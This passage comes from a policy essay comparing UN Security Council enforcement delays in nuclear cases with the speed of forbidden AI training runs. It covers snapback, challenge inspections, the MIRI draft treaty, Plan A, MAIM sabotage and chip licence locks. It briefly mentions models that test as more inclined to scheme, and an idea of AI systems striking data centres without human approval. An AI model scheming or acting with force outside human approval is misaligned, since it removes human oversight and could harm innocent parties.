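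An open breach, such as expelling the inspectors, leaves the Council more time than a secret one. Nobody has to wait for a finding, so the Council can use the whole catch-up time, which in Gan's main example is 365 days at the start of the pause and 175 days after two years. Iran's 177 days would then have been fast enough until shortly before month 24, and its 322 days until about month 5, if the agency had referred the case at once.

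States without a veto, the only ones the Council is likely to act against, probably also have further to go. For a follower that relies on its own research, Gan gives the catch-up time as

$$T(d) = \frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\left[1+\frac{(1-e^{-\gamma L})\,e^{-\gamma d}}{\kappa}\right]$$

where $d$ is the month of the pause, $L$ is how many months the follower is behind, $\kappa$ is its research capacity as a share of the leader's, and $\gamma$ is the monthly growth rate of research capacity, about 5.8 per cent. Take a country one year behind with 1 per cent of the leader's computing power. Its research capacity is 10 per cent of the leader's, because capacity rises with the square root of computing power. It would need 31 months to catch up at the start of the pause and 22 months if it began a year later. Either would be long enough for the sanctions on Iran, with most of a year or more left over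 for detection.

This example leaves out copying, which would shorten the time. A weaker country may also be harder to deter, since it has less to lose if the agreement collapses. In Gan's game, if the leader would gain 60 per cent of the control in a race instead of half, the window needed rises from 6.89 to 11.15 months.

### The case that even days would be too slow

The Security Council imposed sanctions on Iraq four days after it invaded Kuwait in 1990, and on North Korea five days after its first nuclear test. Even sanctions that fast would come too late to stop published model weights from spreading.

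A violator may also be close to finishing when inspectors detect the violation. If they detect it halfway through Gan's scenario, with about three months to go, 28 days of Council deliberation would leave about two months to enforce the order, while 177 days of deliberation would end almost three months after the violator had finished.

Other violations might have no clear start date. In the online debate about the AI Futures Project's proposal, one commenter imagined an Indian company publishing a paper about a training method that seems to make its AI smoother to use. Academics suspect that the model has also become more capable. By the time American regulators have raised this with their Indian counterparts, European and American companies have copied the method, and nobody wants a diplomatic fight over it. A month later, tests suggest that the new models may be more inclined to scheme,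 and the warning takes another month to reach the president.

The story is invented, and its author used it to argue that governments should control chips because governments are too slow to control ideas. But its delays are short compared with those in the real cases. The Board took 684 days to find Iran non-compliant after ElBaradei had reported the breaches in full. AI ideas can spread more easily than centrifuge plants because people can copy them by reading a paper.

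## Could the route through the Council be made faster?

Governments could shorten the wait after a referral by agreeing on the Council's response before anyone breaks the rules. Bargaining took up most of the 322 days between Iran's first referral and the first sanctions, and a penalty agreed in advance leaves less to bargain over. A former head of the IAEA's inspectors has promoted this idea since 2006, and the Council used a version of it in the 2015 deal with Iran.

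### Goldschmidt's standing resolution

Pierre Goldschmidt headed the IAEA's safeguards department when the Iranian case began. In *The Urgent Need to Strengthen the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (2006), he called on the Council to adopt a binding resolution that named no country. The resolution would automatically authorise three steps against any state that the IAEA found in non-compliance.

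*Priority Steps to Strengthen the Nonproliferation Regime* (Goldschmidt, 2007) sets out terms for such a resolution under Chapter VII. The state would have to suspend enrichment and other sensitive work for a time, though it could keep its nuclear power stations running. It would have to give inspectors faster and wider access to people, places and original documents. Other countries could supply it with nuclear material only if inspections were guaranteed to continue even after it left the NPT.

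Eleven years later, Goldschmidt (2018) added a deadline in *Nuclear Nonproliferation*. If the state was not complying within 60 days of a Council resolution on its case, the Council would meet immediately to adopt sanctions. He did not specify how severe the sanctions should be.

Only the suspension would be automatic. Wider access would need a further resolution on the particular state, and Goldschmidt concedes that any permanent member could veto it. Sanctions would also need a further resolution, which could be vetoed too. His plan would make it much harder for the Council to leave a referral unanswered, as it has with Syria's reactor, but a violator protected by a permanent member would face little more than an order to stop.

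Even that order would have come sooner in Iran's first case, where the Council took 177 days from the referral to make suspension mandatory. Goldschmidt believes the Board would have moved faster too. In November 2003 the European governments held back a referral partly because other members feared it would lead to sanctions. He argues that if everyone had known it would lead only to a suspension, they would have had no reason to wait. When the Board met on 26 November 2003, 978 days before the Council's order, Iran had no working centrifuge plant at Natanz.

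This seems too hopeful. Board members avoided the term "non-compliance" because it would have obliged them to refer Iran, and an automatic suspension would have given them another reason to avoid the term. Goldschmidt replies that the Board needs only a simple majority and that no member has a veto. But the Board preferred consensus until August 2005, and Iran ignored the order to suspend when it came.

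### Why the Council never adopted it

Christopher Ford, a former US official who attended the IAEA Board's meetings on Iran, supported a modest version of the plan but did not expect the Council to agree to it. In *The Promise and Problems of Security Council "Automaticity"*, Ford (2009) explains that automatic measures would reverse the effect of the veto, because the Council could stop them only if none of the five permanent members vetoed the decision. The Board would in effect decide who faced penalties, and Ford saw no reason for Russia and China to give up their power to protect Iran. He also distrusted the Board because he had watched it delay referring Iran to the Council for years.

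Ford found no persuasive legal reason why the Council could not bind a state it had not yet identified. The Council had already given general orders of this kind in September 2001, when it told all states to cut off terrorist financing.

Related proposals to deter states from leaving the NPT also made little progress. The only result was Resolution 1887 in 2009, which urged states to act but did not bind them. Ford, in *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal*, blames Russia and China, which he says tolerate the spread of nuclear weapons when it mainly threatens the United States and its allies. Many non-aligned countries also saw the NPT as unfair to states without nuclear weapons and did not want leaving it to become harder. Ford is partisan, but the votes on Iran in 2026 fit his account of Russia and China.

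Ford quotes a much harsher timetable proposed by Bennett Ramberg, another former US official. If a state had not corrected its breach within a set time, the Council would issue a demand in week 1, stop the state's international trade in week 3 and its commercial flights in week 5, blockade it in week 7 and take military action in week 9. A violator with 10,000 H100s that started a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP on the first day of this timetable would finish on day 29, at the start of week 5, when the flights would stop.

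Ford's objection to this plan also applies to an AI agreement. If penalties end once a state corrects its breach, a state caught with a secret enrichment plant can declare the plant, admit inspectors and keep it. A government caught after a forbidden training run could likewise declare the model and keep it. To prevent this, an AI agreement would have to require the government to delete the model, and inspectors might never be sure that no copy remained.

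### How snapback turned the veto round

When the Council endorsed the Iran deal in 2015, it agreed to lift the sanctions in its earlier resolutions but made them easy to restore. The text is in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). Any participating state could notify the Council that it believed another participant was seriously failing to keep its commitments. The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposed one within 10 days, the Council's president had to. If the Council did not adopt such a resolution, the sanctions returned at midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

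Under snapback, Russia could not protect Iran with a veto. To stop the sanctions returning, it needed the Council to pass a resolution, with nine votes in favour and no veto from France, the United Kingdom or the United States. A single permanent member could therefore bring the sanctions back.

The complaining state could also trigger snapback based only on its own belief that Iran was breaking the deal, without a finding or referral from the IAEA's Board. It could stop the process by telling the Council within the 30 days that the problem was resolved.

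The Council used the same method for some nuclear exports to Iran. A commission set up under the deal reviewed proposed sales, and its recommendations took effect unless the Council rejected them within five working days. An AI agreement could use this shorter deadline.

### The 30 days in 2025

France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September the Council voted down a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. A week later the Council rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the sanctions' return until 18 April 2026. According to Jewish Virtual Library's *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231* (2025), nine members voted against the delay, so at most six can have voted for it, too few to pass it even without a veto. The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September in New York, already 28 September in Europe.

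Snapback restored UN sanctions on Iran in 30 days, while the Council took 322 days to impose sanctions after the 2006 referral. Snapback was faster only because the Council had already negotiated the sanctions between 2006 and 2010. No UN sanctions exist for breaking an AI agreement, so to use snapback, governments would first have to negotiate the penalties, then have the Council adopt and immediately suspend them.

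The 30 days also don't include the wait before the notice. According to the United Nations' *No Agreement on Way Forward, UN Political Chief Tells Security Council*, the IAEA says Iran stopped keeping its commitments under the deal on 25 February 2021. The European governments gave notice 1,645 days later, 51 days before their right to do so expired. They had reason to hesitate, because they could carry out the threat only once and Iran had warned in 2015 that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its commitments.

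The United States tried to use snapback in August 2020, two years after it left the Iran nuclear deal. Most Council members said it was no longer a participant and so had lost the right to do this. An AI agreement would need to specify who can complain, and whether a government that has left the agreement still can.

### Sanctions that some states do not recognise

The UN Secretariat treated the sanctions as back in force and restored the list of targeted people and organisations. Russia and China called the procedure flawed and refused to recognise the result. In December 2025 the United Nations recorded a US demand that the Council get its sanctions committee working again. Kossaify (2026), in *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*, reports that almost a year after the sanctions returned, the committee was still unable to function because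 Russia and China rejected its legitimacy.

A sanctions committee decides whom to add to the sanctions list, grants exemptions and looks into violations. These committees normally decide by consensus, so any member can block or delay a decision. Snapback therefore prevented a veto from blocking the return of sanctions, but members could still block decisions about how to run them. An AI agreement could avoid part of this problem by letting the committee decide by majority and appointing its investigators in advance.

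The restored sanctions still have some effect, because governments that recognise them can enforce them. The European Union reimposed its own measures on 29 September 2025. But the sanctions have not got inspectors back to Iran's enriched uranium. The bombing of Iran's nuclear sites makes it hard to tell how much the sanctions could have achieved in normal conditions.

Sanctions for an AI violation would soon affect a state that still had to buy chips from countries that recognised the sanctions, whatever Russia thought of their legality. But a state could finish its training run if it already had enough chips.

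### Inspections within days

Two other treaties set short deadlines for inspections. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state can request a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member state, and the accused state cannot refuse it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has not entered into force, provides for inspections after a suspected nuclear explosion. The deadlines in the table come from the two treaties and their annexes. Each treaty has its own Executive Council.

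| Step | Chemical Weapons Convention | Test ban treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Automatic, unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours | At least 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members, within 96 hours of the request |
| Arrival in the country | At least 12 hours after the accused state receives notice | Within six days of the request |
| Access to the site | Within 108 hours of arrival | As the inspection plan requires |
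| Length of inspection | Up to 84 hours, unless the accused state agrees to more | Up to 60 days, with a possible extension of 70 |
| Report to the UN | No deadline | No deadline |

If chemical weapons inspectors arrived 12 hours after the notice, they would have access to the site within five days of the notice and finish within nine. The final report would be due 30 days later. By contrast, the IAEA took about seven months to request a special inspection in North Korea, and never got one.

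Like snapback, a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention goes ahead unless enough states vote to stop it. Blocking one takes 31 of the 41 votes on the OPCW's Executive Council, so a few allies of the accused state could not do it alone. But both procedures still need a state to start them, and no state requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years, despite the repeated chemical attacks in Syria.

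Similar deadlines would probably let inspectors find an AI cluster, though they might not be able to show what it had been used for. A government could hardly remove 10,000 chips and their cooling equipment in five days without leaving traces, but it could wipe the data centre's files in minutes.

Faster inspections would shorten only the time before a referral. Even if the agency had reported North Korea's second case in one day instead of 119, the Council would still have taken 1,340 days.

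### Would the United States and China bind themselves?

A 30-day clock would be fast enough for some AI violations. If it started on the first day of the 145-day training run, the penalties would arrive 115 days before the run ended. In Gan's main example, it would be fast enough until about month 15 of the pause. But the governments most likely to break an AI agreement have a veto, which Iran did not.

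Snapback could work even against a state with a veto. If China complained about the United States, the suspended penalties would come into force unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them suspended. The United States could vote for that resolution, but China could veto it. The United States could use the same rule to penalise China.

That is also both governments' main reason to refuse. If the agreement copied snapback exactly, a rival could make an accusation and then veto the only resolution that would spare the accused from penalties, even if no inspector had visited the site. Requiring the AI agency to find a violation first would prevent this but bring back some of the delay.

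The United States and China might still agree to give up their vetoes over responses to violations. An agreement is worth little to either country if the other can break it and then veto the response. If neither intended to cheat and both trusted the agency, each might consider it a good bargain to give up its own protection in return for the other doing the same.

There are partial precedents. By joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, all five permanent members accepted challenge inspections on their own territory. Russia and China also voted for snapback in 2015. Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, praised the "clear and transparent mechanism" for removing sanctions and the "reliable filters" for settling disagreements, according to the United Nations.

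However, no permanent member risked sanctions on itself by voting for snapback. The Council also stated in Resolution 2231 that the terms of the Iran deal set no precedent for any other state. Russia and China have since seen the procedure work against their wishes, so they will probably be more careful about accepting it again.

A promise not to use the veto might be easier to obtain. Goldschmidt suggests that each of the five permanent members declare that it does not intend to cast the only veto against sanctions on a state leaving the NPT. A similar promise would apply if the United States were accused of a violation and no other permanent member supported it. But the promise would not be legally binding, and it would not cover vetoes cast together by two permanent members, such as Russia and China.

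The two governments seem more likely to accept fast inspections and a temporary halt to a suspected training run than automatic sanctions. They might accept all three for states without a veto. But no Council procedure can make China or the United States shut down a data centre if it has decided to defy the others.

### Acting on a false finding

The Council's slowness gives an innocent state time to clear itself. The IAEA needed about two years to trace most of the highly enriched particles at Natanz to imported equipment, so an automatic penalty in 2003 might have punished Iran for the wrong offence.

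An AI agency would probably have many false alarms, because it would have to check far more sites than there are violations. Suppose it checks 500 large sites in a year and two of them hide a forbidden run. Its tests catch 90 per cent of real violations but also wrongly flag 1 per cent of innocent sites. If $p$ is the share of sites with a violation, $s$ the share of violations that the tests catch and $f$ the share of innocent sites that they flag, the chance that an alarm is real is

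$$\frac{ps}{ps+(1-p)f}=\frac{0.004\times0.9}{0.004\times0.9+0.996\times0.01}\approx0.27$$

Almost three in four alarms would be false. Automatic sanctions based on these alarms would be indefensible, and the accused governments might well leave the agreement. The agency could investigate each alarm further, but that would use up much of the time that automatic sanctions were meant to save.

A milder automatic measure could still make sense. In this example, halting every suspected run would be worthwhile if the harm from letting a real violation continue was more than about 2.8 times the cost of stopping an innocent project. Stopping one might not cost much. If 100,000 H100s cost $3.1 billion and last four years, leaving them idle for 30 days wastes about $64 million. Goldschmidt similarly defends the suspension he proposes as a precaution rather than a sanction.

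Besides leaving chips idle, a halt could let a rival use false complaints to hold back a competitor. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers some protection against this. If a state abuses its right to request a challenge inspection, the Executive Council must consider making it pay some of the costs. An AI agreement could also limit how often one government can halt another's work without a finding from the agency.

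Refusing entry to inspectors might be a safer trigger than a technical finding because it is much easier to establish. In 1993, North Korea was clearly keeping inspectors out of two sites, even though nobody could say how much plutonium it was hiding. But an innocent government might also refuse entry to protect military secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state restrict access for such reasons, but the state must then make every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion in another way.

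## What could stop a violation without waiting for the Council?

Governments have attacked without the Council's permission in several of the cases described so far, and on one earlier occasion. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, one day after the IAEA's Board found Iran non-compliant and 453 days before the Board referred the case to the Security Council.

| Strike | What came before it | What the inspectors knew | Council's response |
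|---|---|---|---|
| Israel on the Osirak reactor, Iraq, 7 June 1981 | Years of Israeli warnings about the reactor | The IAEA had found no breach | Condemned the strike 12 days later |
| Israel on Al-Kibar, Syria, 6 September 2007 | Israel obtained photographs of the site about six months earlier | Nothing | None |
| United States, Britain and France on Syria, 14 April 2018 | Chemical attack on Douma 7 days earlier | OPCW fact-finders had not yet reached Douma | Rejected a Russian draft condemning the strikes |
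| Israel, later joined by the United States, on Iran, 13 June 2025 | Finding of non-compliance one day earlier | The Board had just made the finding | No resolution condemning the strikes |

The one-day gap in 2025 overstates how fast Israel reacted, because it had been preparing the attack for months.

### What the strikes achieved

The UN Charter bans the use of force between states, except in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs" or when the Council authorises it. The Council authorised none of these strikes. In 1981 Israel claimed self-defence, arguing that it could not wait until the reactor was running. The Council unanimously rejected this in Resolution 487 and called the strike a clear violation of the Charter, though it imposed no penalty. It has never adopted a resolution on an IAEA referral as quickly as it did on this strike. Britain defended the 2018 strikes as a way to relieve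 suffering, a ground that the Charter does not mention. In 2025 Israel and the United States claimed self-defence, but many lawyers rejected the claim because Iran had no bomb and was not about to attack with one.

The strikes had mixed results. Iraq never rebuilt Osirak, but it turned to secret uranium enrichment, which inspectors discovered only in 1991. Historians still argue over whether the strike delayed an Iraqi bomb or made Iraq more determined to build one. In Syria, nobody has found another reactor since 2007. But the bombing destroyed evidence, and Syria cleared away the wreckage before inspectors first visited in June 2008. This is partly why the Board took until 2011 to make its finding.

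Military retaliation for chemical attacks worked less well. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base three days after the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, but the chemical attack on Douma followed a year later.

In Iran, the bombing stopped enrichment at the sites it hit, but it also cost the inspectors their access to the uranium that survived.

Bombing a data centre would destroy its chips, but the violator might keep the model. Developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model so that they can resume training after a breakdown. A government that stored those copies elsewhere could continue training on other chips, if it had enough of them.

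### Enforcement in the MIRI draft

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would make such strikes lawful among its members. Its Executive Council would at first consist of the United States and China, which would have to agree on every decision.

| Step | Who decides | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to a complaint | The accused state | 36 hours to acknowledge it, 5 days to explain |
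| Challenge inspection | Executive Council, by consensus | None for the decision, then access within 24 hours |
| Finding of a violation, and penalties | Executive Council, by consensus | None |
| Protective action | Any member state | None |
| Review of the protective action | Executive Council, by consensus | None |

If the Executive Council approved an inspection as soon as the accused state's five days were up, inspectors could be at the site on day 6. Until then, officials from another member state could search people and vehicles leaving the site. The draft limits inspections to 20 a year in any one country. That seems enough, because in the earlier example of 500 sites, the agency's tests would raise about seven alarms a year.

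After finding a violation, the Executive Council could order more monitoring, make the violating state give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "protective action", which covers cyberattacks on AI projects, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. A state could take protective action alone if it had "credible evidence" that someone was trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement. It would have to publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping, and the other members would promise not to retaliate.

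The text lists the Security Council as one of several things to try first, alongside sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans. These steps are not required in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", which could describe almost any large training run. Scher and colleagues hope their short deadlines will lead states to wait for a ruling before acting. But the Executive Council shares the Security Council's weakness of having no deadline for deciding.

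The draft also includes a veto. If China accused the United States of a secret training run, both the inspection and any finding would need American consent. China could still impose its own sanctions without that consent, but protective action is the only measure in the draft that would physically stop the run. The draft therefore leaves force or sabotage as the main response to a violation by either of the two countries most able to commit one.

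*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, avoids this problem by giving its Executive Council 15 seats and letting a majority order an inspection. The five permanent members of the Security Council would each have a seat but no veto. An accused government could still object to the proposed inspectors, since both drafts require it to approve the team. The United States and China may also prefer the two-member version because nobody could outvote them.

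The legal basis for protective action is weak. Both drafts rely on the right of self-defence, but a training run is hard to describe as an armed attack. Members could agree not to complain about strikes on one another, although under Article 103 of the Charter their duties to the UN override any other treaty. The drafts also allow strikes on non-members, whose rights the members could not waive.

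### Computing capacity as a hostage

Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as part of *AI 2040*, relies less on legal procedure. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the United States and China would move their chips to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", where each country's auditors could monitor the other's activity. There would be no global regulator. If one country cheated, the other would see it and could resume its own development, the same response as in Gan's model.

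By then, however, a race would be much faster. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique by a research organisation that is broadly sympathetic to the plan, works through the numbers. Plan A slows software but lets computing capacity grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year therefore takes

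$$\frac{365}{5^2}\approx 15 \text{ days in 2033,} \qquad \frac{365}{5^4}\approx 0.6 \text{ days in 2040}$$

Even the Council's 28-day response to Iraq would be too slow in either year.

Plan A would make the new capacity easy to destroy. The United States would build its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in Canada. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, the sites would be in third countries so that a rival could destroy them without bloodshed or a world war. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted "continue" messages from the other.

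Forethought doubts that this would work in practice. Detecting a breach could take days, during which the violator could copy its model out of the data centre. The violator might also have secretly disabled the shutdown mechanism, or be ready to fly in troops to defend the site. A third power would complicate the arrangement. If Europe's data centres were within China's reach but not America's, the United States would have to trust China to destroy them.

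Forethought's main worry is that the injured country would choose not to act. Nuclear deterrence keeps the peace because each side expects retaliation if it attacks. Under Plan A, the same fear would protect the violator, because a country that destroyed its rival's data centres could expect to lose its own. China would lose especially heavily by punishing an American breach this way. Under the plan, it would have 20 per cent of the world's computing capacity in 2040, and the United States would have 35 per cent. If both lost everything except the older chips they had put in storage, China would have 8 per cent and the United States 80 per cent.

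A separate essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan provides no response between a complaint and destruction. In one scene from *AI 2040*, a Chinese company finds a promising method that American regulators want to ban, and the two presidents settle the matter by shouting and threatening each other. The essay asks why either government would put its economy at a rival's mercy without knowing how they would settle such disputes. It adds that experts would probably disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous, whereas radar can detect a missile launch. One of Plan A's authors replied that handling disputes case by case would still be better than the present situation, and invited critics to suggest a better procedure.

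The reply is fair if the comparison is with having no agreement. But a country that can respond only with destruction will probably let small violations pass, and Hayden and colleagues expected Iran to start with small violations.

Slowing the growth of computing capacity instead would leave more time to respond. Forethought leans towards this approach, which would ban new chips and factories but let software advance slowly. But software leaks, so hidden projects could benefit from what the open ones discovered.

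### Threatening sabotage without an agreement

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that governments would sabotage a dangerous AI project whether or not they had a treaty. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that saw a rival close to dominance would first interfere covertly with its training runs and then, if necessary, fire missiles at its data centres. If every state expected this, none would try to gain dominance. They think the leading AI powers are already in this position.

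No inspector or council would have to agree, so the response could in principle begin the same day. Scher and colleagues cite the precedent of Stuxnet, the computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly used against Iran's centrifuges.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford is sceptical of sabotage, and Stuxnet gives some reason for doubt. It destroyed many centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and had more running a few years later. Sabotaging a training run might likewise set the violator back only to its last saved copy. The violator might also mistake the sabotage for an ordinary fault, which would avoid a crisis but would not deter anyone.

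MAIM also depends on each side knowing what would provoke an attack. A model becomes dangerous gradually, and two governments may disagree about when it has become dangerous. A state that expects sabotage has good reason to put its chips underground or spread them over several sites. It might also attack first. The threat probably works best against a single large data centre above ground, which inspectors could monitor anyway.

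### Chips that need permission to run

A technical limit could stop a run without an attack or a vote. Scher and colleagues describe a licensing scheme in which every new AI chip contains a lock and works only while several governments keep renewing its permission. If one government refused, the chip would stop when its licence expired. The most computing a violator could still do after the last renewal is

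$$C_{\max} = N \times s \times u \times L$$

where $L$ is the length of the licence in seconds and the other symbols are those used earlier for training time. With H100s at 40 per cent utilisation, this gives:

| Length of licence | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $1.4 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP | $1.4 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP |
| 1 day | $3.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP | $3.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP |
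| 7 days | $2.4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP | $2.4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP |
| 30 days | $1.0 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP | $1.0 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP |

With a 30-day licence, a violator that expelled the inspectors just after a renewal could still complete about a fifth of a training run of $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP on 100,000 H100s, compared with less than 1 per cent with a one-day licence. Short licences are riskier for everyone else, because a lost connection or a political quarrel could shut down chips that hospitals and banks depend on. Each licensing government could in effect shut down its rivals' computers by refusing a renewal.

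This may be why Scher and colleagues leave licensing out of their draft and mention it only as an option, along with switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips. The hardware is not ready either. They call for research into tamper-resistant locks and would at first rely on inspectors with physical access.

MIRI's *Summary* explains that under its draft agreement, a site must shut down if inspectors cannot verify what its chips are doing. The agency would not have to prove that anyone had trained a forbidden model. It could also pause an approved run if it found something alarming. Under a similar nuclear rule, North Korea's refusal of access in 1993 would have required a shutdown.

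Someone still has to turn off the data centre's power, and if the site is on the violator's territory, the government can remove the inspectors and reconnect the supply or run the site on generators. A lock inside the chip is harder for the government to undo, and a site in another country is even harder for it to take back.

None of these limits would affect chips that nobody had registered, or chips made before the locks existed. A country that can make its own chips could leave the locks out. Locks and power cuts also cannot recall model weights that are already online, or stop people from reading about a better training method. If a licensed data centre were secretly training a forbidden model, its licence would keep renewing until someone noticed.

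### Acting fast on the wrong evidence

On 7 March 2003, ElBaradei told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. The United States and Britain invaded 13 days later without a new resolution authorising it. Their own searches afterwards found no such programme, so the inspectors had been better informed than the governments that acted without waiting for the Council.

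How much certainty a government needs before acting should depend on what a mistake would cost. In the earlier false-alarm example, acting on every alarm made sense if the harm avoided was at least 2.8 times the cost of a wrongful intervention. That threshold is roughly $180 million for a 30-day halt of 100,000 H100s and, before counting any deaths or retaliation, $8.7 billion for a strike that destroyed the chips.

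This calculation does little to restrain a government that believes a violation could kill everyone, because almost any alarm would seem to justify a strike. The MIRI draft is written for governments that hold this belief. Forethought suggests that reliable AI systems could one day bomb data centres without human approval, so that leaders could not hesitate. But at the error rate in the example, almost three in four strikes would hit sites that had not violated the agreement.

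A strike could also escalate. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when other states bombed them. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear sites before China's first test in 1964 and decided against it. A strike on an American or Chinese data centre today would be an attack on a nuclear power, which might retaliate even if it had promised in a treaty not to. Pausing a run or letting a licence lapse is much safer, because other governments can reverse it if they turn out to be wrong.

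### What would remain for the Council

Even a state that acts alone in self-defence must report to the Council immediately under Article 51, and its right to act lasts only until the Council has taken the necessary measures. Only the Council can remove the legal doubt about a strike by authorising it, as it did in November 1990 for the war to free Kuwait. There might be time to ask for authorisation if the threat takes months to develop, such as a half-built secret data centre in a country that no permanent member protects.

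The Council can also make sanctions last. A few governments could cut off a violator's supply of new chips without the UN, because only a few companies make them. But blocking its banks, its oil sales or its purchases through front companies requires many more states to cooperate. A binding resolution obliges all of them to do so, even when this conflicts with their existing contracts or treaties.

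The Council would be hardest to replace in dealing with states outside the agreement. A treaty cannot bind a country that has not signed it, and a country that has signed can leave. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice and make the departing state hand over or disable its chips first, but the state might refuse. The Council can impose sanctions even on a state that has left a treaty, as it did on North Korea in 2006.

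The Council could also act before anyone breaks the rules. In Resolution 1540 of 2004, it ordered every state to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists. A similar resolution could require all states to register large clusters of AI chips and to ban unlicensed training runs on their territory. The five permanent members would have to agree, but they could take a year without giving any violator a head start.
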